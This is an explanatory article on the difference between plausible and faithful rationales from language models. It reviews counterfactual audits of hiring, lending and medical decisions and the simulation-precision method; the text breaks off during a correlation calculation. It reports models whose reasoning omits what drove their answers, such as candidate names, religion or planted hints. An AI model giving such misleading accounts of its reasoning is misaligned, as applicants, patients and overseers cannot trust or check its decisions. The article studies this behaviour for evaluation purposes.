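# Why high human ratings do not show that a language model's rationale is faithful

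## What it means for a rationale to be convincing and to be faithful

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. An employer can use one to sort job applications, a hospital to rank patients by urgency, and a funder to screen bids. The model can also write a reason for each decision, called a rationale. A rationale can come after the answer, as a post-hoc explanation, or before it, as a reasoning trace (or chain of thought) that ends in the answer. To check such a system, organisations often ask people to rate how clear, useful or convincing its rationales are, typically on a five-point scale.

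A rating of this kind records a reader's impression of a text. Researchers who study how to explain machine-learning systems distinguish between plausibility, which is how convincing a rationale is to its readers, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the terms in much the same way for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. A third property, correctness, belongs to the decision rather than the rationale. The decision to reject the applicant was correct if the applicant was unsuitable for the job.

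### An invented applicant

In a hypothetical case, a model rejects a job applicant and gives "no team leadership" as its reason. Reviewers read the application and the reason, and rate the reason 4.6 out of 5 on average. An auditor then reruns the model on altered copies of the application, known as counterfactuals. The model still rejects the applicant when the auditor adds six years of team leadership, but accepts when the auditor restores the original and changes only the graduation year, from 1988 to 2012.

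The rationale is plausible but, on this evidence, unfaithful. The applicant with a 2012 degree and no leadership experience passed, so the lack of leadership experience was not sufficient for rejection. Adding leadership experience did not reverse the original decision, so the rejection did not depend on the combination of the degree date and the lack of leadership experience either. The test cannot exclude a small effect, since the missing experience may have shifted some internal score without moving it across the threshold.

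The auditor would also want to repeat each test. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, and that deleting a comma can change its answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that such effects made models switch answers around 1% to 5% of the time. A single reversal is therefore weak evidence that the graduation year mattered. The evidence is good if the reversal recurs over many runs and does not occur when the auditor edits the applicant's hobbies instead.

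Whether the rejection was correct is still open. Small changes to the story separate all three properties.

| Stated reason | What decided the case | The applicant | Plausible | Faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No team leadership" | Graduation year | Met every requirement | Yes | No | No |
| "Graduated in 1988" | Graduation year | Met every requirement | No | Yes | No |
| "Application uses two columns" | Graduation year | Lacked a licence the job requires | No | No | Yes |

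Reviewers will give the reason in the middle row a low rating because it is a bad reason to reject anyone, even though it is the only one of the three from which they could learn what the model did.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give hypothetical cases of explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In one, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, but its prediction is actually based on the number of days since the last appointment. A physician who finds the cited factors medically sensible may not look further. In another, a pupil asks for the value of 5!. If the model had memorised the answer, a faithful explanation would be that it had done so, which would teach the pupil no arithmetic. The working 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 is better teaching even if the model never did it. It is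 therefore reasonable to want plausibility from a tutor, but relying on it is a problem when someone uses the rationale as evidence of how the model reached its decision, as the physician does. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

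### What readers' judgements measure

The distinction between convincing and faithful explanations is older than language models that write their own rationales. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, discussed simple models, such as decision trees, that researchers fit to a complicated model to explain it. In Herman's terms, a descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive explanation gives up some of that match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. The term "persuasive" is not a criticism. Cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can read it is persuasive in this sense, and often sensible.

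The worry was that choosing explanations through user studies could favor unfaithful ones. People trust a model more, and feel they understand it better, when it fits what they already expect. If their expectations are wrong, a study that scores trust will, past some point, give higher scores to explanations that match the users' mistakes, even as those explanations become less faithful to the model. Publication makes this worse because researchers copy the methods that scored well without knowing how much of the score came from pleasing users.

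Herman proposed doing the work in two steps: build the descriptive explanation first, then adapt it for readers, so that the cost of adapting stays visible. An alternative was to write the reader's expectations openly into the quantity that the explanation method minimises, as a penalty:

C × Σ (y_user(x) − y_expl(x))²

Here y_user(x) is the output the user expects for input x, y_expl(x) is the output the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how far the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. The larger C is, the more strongly the penalty pulls the explanation towards what the user already believed. Neither precaution is possible with a language model's rationale, because the model produces it in one step, already adapted to readers, and there is no separate descriptive version to compare it with.

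Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. To judge faithfulness, a person would have to compare the explanation with what the model did, and a person who already knew that would not need the explanation. People who score explanations must therefore be comparing them with their own idea of a good reason for the decision, so their scores measure plausibility. The same objection applies to grading a model's explanations against ones that people wrote. This rewards explanations that give the reasoning the model should have followed. It is most misleading when the model has made a mistake, because a faithful explanation should then show the faulty reasoning.

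People can still help evaluate rationales in ways other than rating them. The auditor in the invented case does so by watching the model's behaviour. Researchers can also ask readers to predict the model's outputs on counterfactuals from its rationale, then compute simulation precision, which is the share of those predictions that match the actual outputs.

An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it does not reflect how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that processes a text and displays a heat map, which colours the words that supposedly mattered most to its output. The system colours random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the first kind of map convincing and the second kind silly, so they accept the right outputs and doubt the wrong ones.

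Suppose the system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A user who accepts every answer scores 70. A user who accepts the answers with coloured nouns and reverses the answers with coloured commas scores 100. Yet the colours were random, so any coloured word that influenced the answer was coloured by luck. The user has exploited a correlation between how good an explanation looks and whether the answer is correct. Any such correlation, however weak, will improve users' performance, but the improvement does not measure faithfulness.

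Plausibility also depends on the audience. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a lay reader may find technical vocabulary convincing where a doctor notices flawed reasoning. A score of 4.6 therefore reflects both the text and the panel that rated it. Specialists can better check the medicine or the hiring criteria, but they are no better able to tell whether the rationale reflects how the model reached its answer.

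### How much a high rating is worth as evidence

Plausibility could still be a sign of faithfulness, in the way that fever is a sign of infection without being one. Whether it is depends on two frequencies: how often faithful rationales earn high ratings, and how often unfaithful ones do. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* gives the general rule, which is to compare the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true with its probability if the hypothesis is false. The ratio of the two is the Bayes factor. Write F for "the rationale is faithful" and H for "the rationale earns a high rating", and treat faithfulness for the moment as a yes-or-no matter:

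Bayes factor = P(H | F) / P(H | not F)

P(F | H) = P(F) × P(H | F) / [P(F) × P(H | F) + P(not F) × P(H | not F)]

In another invented example, suppose that 60% of a system's rationales are faithful, and that 82% of the faithful ones and 80% of the unfaithful ones get a high rating. Out of 1,000 rationales, 492 of the 600 faithful ones and 320 of the 400 unfaithful ones are then rated highly. The probability that a highly rated rationale is faithful is 492/812, or about 0.61, compared with 0.60 for a rationale whose rating is unknown. The Bayes factor is 1.025, so a high rating is almost no evidence of faithfulness.

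The mistake in treating high ratings as proof of faithfulness is to consider only that 82% of faithful rationales received them. That figure would validate the ratings if few unfaithful rationales were also rated highly. Had only 20% of unfaithful rationales received high ratings, a high rating would have raised the probability that a rationale was faithful from 0.60 to 0.86.

A thousand reviewers would give a more precise average rating than ten, but no better evidence of faithfulness, because they all read the same text. A reader who sees only the case file and the rationale is equally likely to rate a given text highly whether or not it is faithful. The two rates, 82% and 80%, can therefore differ only to the extent that the model writes different texts when its rationale is faithful and when it is not. If it writes equally well in both situations, the Bayes factor is 1, regardless of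 how many readers there are or how skilled they are.

A modern language model can probably write invented reasons about as convincingly as true ones. It learns from human writing, which includes countless explanations of why people decided things, so it can produce the sort of reason a person would give for almost any decision. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences among responses to train the model further. Agarwal and colleagues argue that rewarding responses for seeming coherent to a human evaluator optimises for plausibility. An invented reason can earn that reward as well as a true one can.

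*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested the faithfulness of rationales experimentally, but did not measure how human readers reacted to them. Training usually relies on a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge and, like the judge, sees only the text. In one of the two set-ups, Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, chose a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence that mentioned someone's profession. The prompt warned it against stereotypes linking professions to gender. When a reward model picked the best of up to 16 responses, the share of stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%. The share of reasoning traces that acknowledged the profession rose by less than half as much, from 23.3% to 30.3%. The researchers then trained models on the reward models' preferences. Across both set-ups, the influence of information the models had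 been told not to use grew in seven of eight comparisons, while acknowledgement of it grew more slowly or shrank.

A high rating can even be evidence that a rationale is unfaithful. Chua and Evans inserted cues into exam questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured answer B, and collected cases where the cue made a model switch its answer. They paired responses that reached the same answer to the same question, one acknowledging the cue and the other giving a confident argument that omitted it. GPT-4o then scored each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed instructions. Excluding ties, the unfaithful response scored higher between 63% and 71% of the time, depending on the model that wrote it. A fabricated argument sounds more decisive and knowledgeable than an admission of deferring to a professor. GPT-4o was a substitute for a reward model, and human raters might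 have chosen differently. But if people share this preference, faithful rationales will earn high ratings less often than unfaithful ones. If, hypothetically, 60% of faithful rationales and 80% of unfaithful ones earned high ratings, a high rating would lower the probability of faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.53.

None of this implies that rationales are usually false. They can carry real information about a model, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found when it used them to predict models' behaviour. That finding could justify a starting figure higher than 0.60, but it does not make a highly rated rationale more trustworthy than a poorly rated one.

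A high rating would be evidence of faithfulness if unfaithful rationales looked worse to raters. That might happen if a model became vague or contradicted itself whenever it made up a reason. It would also happen if raters had evidence beyond the text. Ferreira and colleagues gave their reward model an extra input showing whether the forbidden information had affected the answer, and the language model then produced fewer misleading explanations. Likewise, reviewers who saw the auditor's counterfactuals would be unlikely to give "no team leadership" a 4.6 as an explanation of the rejection.

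Even an obvious error in a rationale does not settle whether the rationale is faithful. If a rationale cites "no team leadership" when the application lists six years of leading a team, reviewers will rightly mark it down. But the model may have misread the application and rejected the person for exactly that reason, in which case the rationale is faithful even though the decision is wrong.

### Degrees of faithfulness, and tests that disagree

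To learn whether ratings indicate faithfulness for a particular system, someone has to sort its rationales by faithfulness without relying on readers' impressions, and then compare how the groups score. The yes-or-no test of faithfulness used above is too crude for this. Any explanation simpler than the process it describes leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, the hiring model's rationales might be quite faithful for recent graduates and very unfaithful for people who graduated before 1995.

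Omissions also make faithfulness harder to grade. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) distinguish incomplete reasoning traces from unfaithful ones. A common test inserts a hint into the prompt and marks the trace as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the trace doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed this test counted as faithful under other tests.

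Such conflicts can be a matter of logic and not of sloppy measurement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The criteria apply to explanations that name or weight features of the input, a simpler form than free text. All three look at the score a model gives to its own decision:

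- Infidelity uses the weights as predictions of how far the score will fall when particular features are removed, and takes the average squared error. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the named features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the named features are removed. Higher is better.

In a worked example, the input has four features and the full score is 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three competing explanations each assign a weight to every feature and list the two features with the largest weights.

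| Weights for features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one criterion. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, yet the two features it names support only 1 point of the score on their own. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone has little effect, but removing both lowers the score by 19 points. The features interact, and the three criteria treat that interaction differently.

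Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflict to the explanations themselves. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but naming a feature does not specify which claim the explanation makes. "No team leadership" could mean that the rejection depended on the missing experience, or that the missing experience was enough for a rejection. The invented rationale is wrong on both readings, because adding the experience did not prevent the rejection and a later graduation year did, though real cases are often less clear.

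One example comes from lending, where US law requires creditors to give the principal reasons for a refusal. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, though neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method for dividing joint effects assigns 2 points to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the unlisted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. Whether this notice is more faithful than one listing the interacting factors depends on whether its purpose is to apportion responsibility or to show the applicant what to fix.

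With free text, someone also has to decide what counts as acknowledging a factor. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning traces, all from cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The classifiers rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the traces faithful. The most lenient (82.6%) combined keyword matching with a panel of language models, and the strictest (69.7%) checked whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, these two classifiers rated 97.3% and 53.9% of the traces faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under the lenient classifier and seventh under the strict one.

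Improvement on one test of faithfulness does not guarantee improvement on another. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do better on one test of their reasoning traces and checked three related tests. Scores on the related tests rose in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and in 51 of 72 on another. A statement such as "faithful rationales earn high ratings 82% of the time" therefore has no definite meaning unless its author says which test was used to identify the faithful rationales.

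## Hiring and medical rationales that leave out what changed the decision

In both hiring and medicine, researchers have found real models giving rationales that leave out the deciding factor, as in the example of the invented applicant. They tested faithfulness with counterfactuals, and most did not ask anyone to rate the rationales.

### Résumés that differ only in the name

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models decide which applicants to interview. They took 111 real résumés from information technology (IT) workers and changed only the names and pronouns on each to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate. Economists have long tested employers this way, by sending them matched applications under different names.

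Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With simple prompts, the warnings seemed to work, because interview rates hardly differed between groups. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from the text they had taken from Meta's careers page.

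Asking for reasoning before the answer did not reliably remove the racial gap. The gap disappeared in three commercial models when the prompt described Meta, but it returned when the prompt also called for a top candidate. Where the gaps were statistically significant, Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender. In their forum post about the work, *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, they report examining over 1,000 responses.

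The closest check involved Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In one setting, its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates and for female candidates. Changing the name changed the decision for 63 résumés, and none of the reasoning traces for those résumés acknowledged a demographic factor.

One of the printed examples is the résumé of a military IT specialist with about 20 years' experience and a degree in electrical engineering. Claude accepted it under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. Both traces list the experience, the degree and the leadership roles as strengths, and both list the military background and the résumé's format as concerns. Claude concluded that Williams's skills were transferable, but that the same background might not put Baker in the top tier. If only qualifications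 count, at least one decision is wrong, but either trace alone looks like ordinary screening.

### Why one file cannot reveal the effect

A recruiter sees Baker's application under only one name, with one decision and one rationale. To find out whether the name affected the decision, someone has to rerun the model under another name. A careful recruiter can check that Baker's experience is military and consider whether that matters for the job, but the results of those checks will be the same whether or not the name changed the decision.

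Reading more files does not solve the problem, because if the model accepts more women than men, the women may have sent better applications. Many of the rationales may also omit nothing important, because a 12-point gap means that the name changed at least 12 decisions in every 100 pairs and may have made no difference to the other 88.

A single reversal does not show which group a model favours overall. In a larger audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictional candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. If race had no effect, the two counts should be about equal. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-sounding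 names. Someone who saw only one of the 443 pairs would have concluded that the model favoured Black-sounding names.

Some of Claude's 63 reversals may similarly be due to chance or to something else about the names. Karvonen and Marks have separate evidence that race and gender mattered, at least in four models whose internal workings they could edit. Using a different set of texts, they identified the patterns of internal activity that distinguish Black from White and male from female candidates, then set those patterns to a neutral midpoint while the models screened résumés. With this change, the gaps typically fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. They could not edit Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini, the models whose reasoning they had searched.

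### Other hiring models and other formats

The experiments covered two racial groups, two genders and one industry. A commenter on the forum post objected that the prompts barely described the job, and the post's author agreed. A name may be more likely to change the decision when the job description is vague.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same résumés, this time for a software engineering job. They counted a factor as unmentioned if it shifted decisions but no more than 30% of the responses in the reversed pairs cited it as a reason. By that standard, five models had an unmentioned preference for women, and five for candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations. The effects were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than the largest gaps in the earlier study.

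The same method showed a hidden effect of religion on loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed their debt-to-income ratio when it approved the loan, but called the same ratio an insurmountable concern when it rejected it. Across 2,500 applications, signalling a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. In the pairs where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion.

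Some models do mention demographics. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. A reader of Grok's traces would know that the model had detected the applicant's likely race. But in loan cases the traces sometimes added that such details were irrelevant, and a reader cannot check that claim without a counterfactual either.

Gao and colleagues audited models released up to April 2026. Most of those released since 2024 favoured Black-sounding names, by at most 3 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap by race or gender. This is some evidence that newer models are less biased, but the prompts demanded a one-word answer and gave few details about the job. Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias until they added realistic context. The models in the audit gave no reasons, so it cannot show whether newer models more often state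 what influenced their decisions.

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. The models chose the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. When they scored the CVs one at a time, the difference between men's and women's scores was negligible. An employer who audits only a model's scores could therefore miss a preference that appears when the model compares candidates.

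Deleting names does not fully remove bias, and the direction of the bias can change. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on anonymised résumés that still listed languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models could infer ethnicity and gender from these details, and they favoured the markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking for explanations may have increased the bias.

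### Comparing what mattered with what the model mentions

Name-swapping tests only the factors a researcher already suspects. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test all the main facts in a question and compare their effects on the model's answer with its explanations.

Their opening example has two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the older candidate, now a woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

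The full method has six steps:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question, such as the candidates' ages, and suggests other values for them.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same.
3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten question 50 times, explaining its answer each time.
4. The researchers calculate how far each change shifted the answers. This is the concept's causal effect.
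5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and judges which concepts they present as influences. The share that present a concept this way is its explanation-implied effect.
6. The researchers correlate the two sets of numbers. The result is the faithfulness score.

The causal effect in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For a single change it is

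effect = Σ P(answer | changed question) × ln[P(answer | changed question) / P(answer | original question)]

The sum runs over the possible answers. In the nursing example, swapping the genders raised the probability of choosing the older candidate from 0.26 to 0.70 and lowered the probability of choosing the younger one from 0.74 to 0.30. The effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. If the swap had changed nothing, the effect would be 0. The explanation-implied effect of gender is 0 because no explanation mentioned gender.

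A score of 1 means concepts with larger effects get proportionally more mentions. A score near 0 means mentions have no such relation to effects, and a negative score means the explanations tend to cite concepts that mattered less. Because 50 answers give only a rough estimate, Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pools information across questions and assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

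The study tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% probability of containing the true score under the statistical model.

| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
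| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

All the scores are above zero, so the explanations carried some information about what influenced the answers. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence.

One medical question concerns a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. It asks for the best long-term treatment. These are the figures for three of the concepts in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers:

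| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

The patient's mental status had the largest effect of any concept in the question, yet Claude's explanations never cited it. A doctor relying on them to learn what the recommendation depended on would have looked at her blood pressure and pulse instead. The score for this question was −0.27, though its interval runs from −0.75 to 0.22.

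Unfaithful explanations can also accompany sensible answers. Another question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is "generally incompetent". The models almost always answered that this could not be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the men's incomes from the question, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The actions were just as ambiguous, so ambiguity alone could not explain the original answer. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models to be cautious when a question mentions social identity.

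GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question, although the men's wealth had a substantial effect and only 2% of its explanations cited it. The score was high because the explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had a larger effect. A model can therefore score well while its explanations omit what a user would most want to know. GPT-3.5 had the highest overall score on the social-bias questions, but its explanations were more likely than GPT-4o's to hide social bias.

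The samples were small, GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when rewriting the questions, and the method can fail when two concepts are closely related. The main results cover only models released by mid-2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

### Three probes of medical reasoning

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, put 100 medical exam questions to each of three more recent models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, and probed their explanations in three ways. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of such tests, calls the study the closest existing attempt to measure faithfulness in clinical reasoning, but notes that it is small and uses only multiple-choice questions.

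The first probe tested whether the evidence a model cited was necessary for its answer. The model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer.

This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. One question describes a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair, light skin and a distinctive blood smear, which together point to a rare immune disorder. A doctor who used all of these clues could still make the diagnosis if any one were removed. The blanking was also incomplete. After the researchers removed "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still said the baby had been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections.

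A larger test has the same problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) removed cited concepts from 150 exam questions and found that six models changed their answers 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But correct answers may be more common on questions with several clues, where losing one matters less. Some of the changes may also be noise, since just rewording a question changed 10% to 51% of answers, depending on the model.

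Afolabi and colleagues also found that blanking out text corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, which they took as a sign of post-hoc explanation. For ChatGPT-5, the rates were 31% and 5%. However, ChatGPT-5 had answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly, so the 31% is based on only eight questions. On average, the removals corrected about 2.5 answers and spoiled about 4.6, so accuracy fell from 92% to 90%.

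The second probe tested whether models would pick an answer because of its position. Before each question, the researchers showed three examples in which the correct answer was always B. The models wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. Their explanations never mentioned position, but it had little influence on their answers. Earlier studies had found models susceptible to this kind of cue, so newer models may have improved, or these questions may have been too easy to expose the weakness.

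The third probe produced the clearest evidence of unfaithfulness. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" when B was wrong, and accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. It is perhaps understandable that a model trained to obey instructions would follow the hint, but an explanation that presents the answer as a medical conclusion conceals where it came from. A keyword search found that none of the 100 explanations from ChatGPT-5 or from Gemini acknowledged the hint. Claude acknowledged it in 51, and was about as likely to follow the hint whether or not it acknowledged it. The search could have missed subtle acknowledgements.

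The study also collected ratings, but of different texts. Five physicians and ten lay people read the models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted on an internet forum. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote it.

| Measure | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions: followed the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Exam questions: acknowledged the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |
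| Forum answers: logical consistency (physicians) | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Forum answers: medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Forum answers: trustworthiness (lay readers) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

The physicians in the study by Afolabi and colleagues saw only the forum posts and the answers, so their scores measure plausibility and correctness, although the paper describes them as assessments of faithfulness. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy between the three models, while the lay readers trusted all three about equally. Lay readers' trust in individual answers correlated with the physicians' accuracy scores for Gemini (0.47) but hardly at all for ChatGPT-5 (0.03).

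The three models received almost the same scores for logical consistency, although Claude acknowledged misleading hints far more often than the other two. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers three models and two different tasks. Nobody rated the explanations that followed a wrong hint, so the study cannot show whether physicians would have found them less convincing than the others.

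## Ratings of explanations compared with how well they predict the model

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) compared people's ratings of explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a test of the models' behaviour. Newer models have since replaced both, but researchers still use the method and argue about its results.

### From an explanation to a prediction

The paper opens with an example in which a user asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answers yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. The argument is sound and easy to follow. Anyone who took it for GPT-4's real reason would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but GPT-4 answers that pork belly is not hard to find there.

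Chen and colleagues turned this kind of check into a procedure:

1. The model answers a yes-or-no question and explains its answer. Each question requires several facts, as in "Would a pear sink in water?"
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write ten related questions per explanation, aiming for ones whose answers a reader could infer from it.
3. Three people read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and infer how the model would answer each related question. If the explanation does not point to an answer, they say so, and the question drops out.
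4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers count the matches.

The share of matches is the simulation precision:

precision = (1/n) × Σ [h(x′) = m(x′)]

Here n is the number of related questions left after step 3, h(x′) is the reader's prediction for question x′, and m(x′) is the model's answer. The square bracket is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If the pork belly question were the only related question, the BLT explanation would score 0. If there were three more questions and the model matched the reader's predictions on all of them, the explanation would score 0.75.

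Readers had to follow the explanation even where it was wrong. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, the reader should predict that the model will say pigs can too. Readers could use their own knowledge only to supply facts the explanation left out, such as that pigs are omnivores.

People can therefore help to test faithfulness even though, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, they cannot judge it. Their predictions, unlike their ratings, can be checked against the model's answers. Even if a reader finds the BLT explanation excellent, the reader's wrong prediction about pork belly still lowers the explanation's score.

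Rewording the rating question to ask about faithfulness does not give users a way to check it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), an earlier study that also used prediction tests, asked users to score from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". It told them to disregard whether the system's prediction was correct.

Chen and colleagues first checked that precision could distinguish very bad explanations from ordinary ones. They forced the model to defend the opposite answer to questions it had answered correctly. For example, a model that had correctly said that pears float might have to argue that fruit is denser than water. A reader would then expect it to say that apples sink, but it would not. Precision was 83.4% for the normal explanations and 38.2% for the forced ones, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

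Among ordinary explanations, precision ranged from 76.8% to 83.9%, depending on the model and the type of explanation. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, but reasoning traces had no clear advantage over post-hoc explanations. On a second task, in which the models chose the more helpful of two replies, GPT-4 replaced the human readers. The models were correct less often on this task than on the first (66.7% against 75.9%), but their explanations were more precise (89.0% against 79.8%), so a model's answers can be predictable even when they are wrong.

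### Precision and plausibility

Two models each wrote one reasoning trace and one post-hoc explanation per question. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate the plausibility of all four explanations, based on whether the facts were correct and the logic held together. They calculated how closely the ratings followed precision within each question, then averaged the results across questions. This keeps a question's difficulty from affecting the comparison.

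| Comparison | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility rating and precision | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| One rater and another | 0.388 | 0.376 |

Both statistics run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Pearson's uses the scores themselves and Spearman's uses only their order.

The raters agreed with one another only moderately, and inconsistent ratings cannot correlate strongly with anything. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, for which the correlation between raters can stand in:

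Pearson: 0.012 / √0.388 ≈ 0.019

Spearman: 0.021 / √0.376 ≈ 0.034

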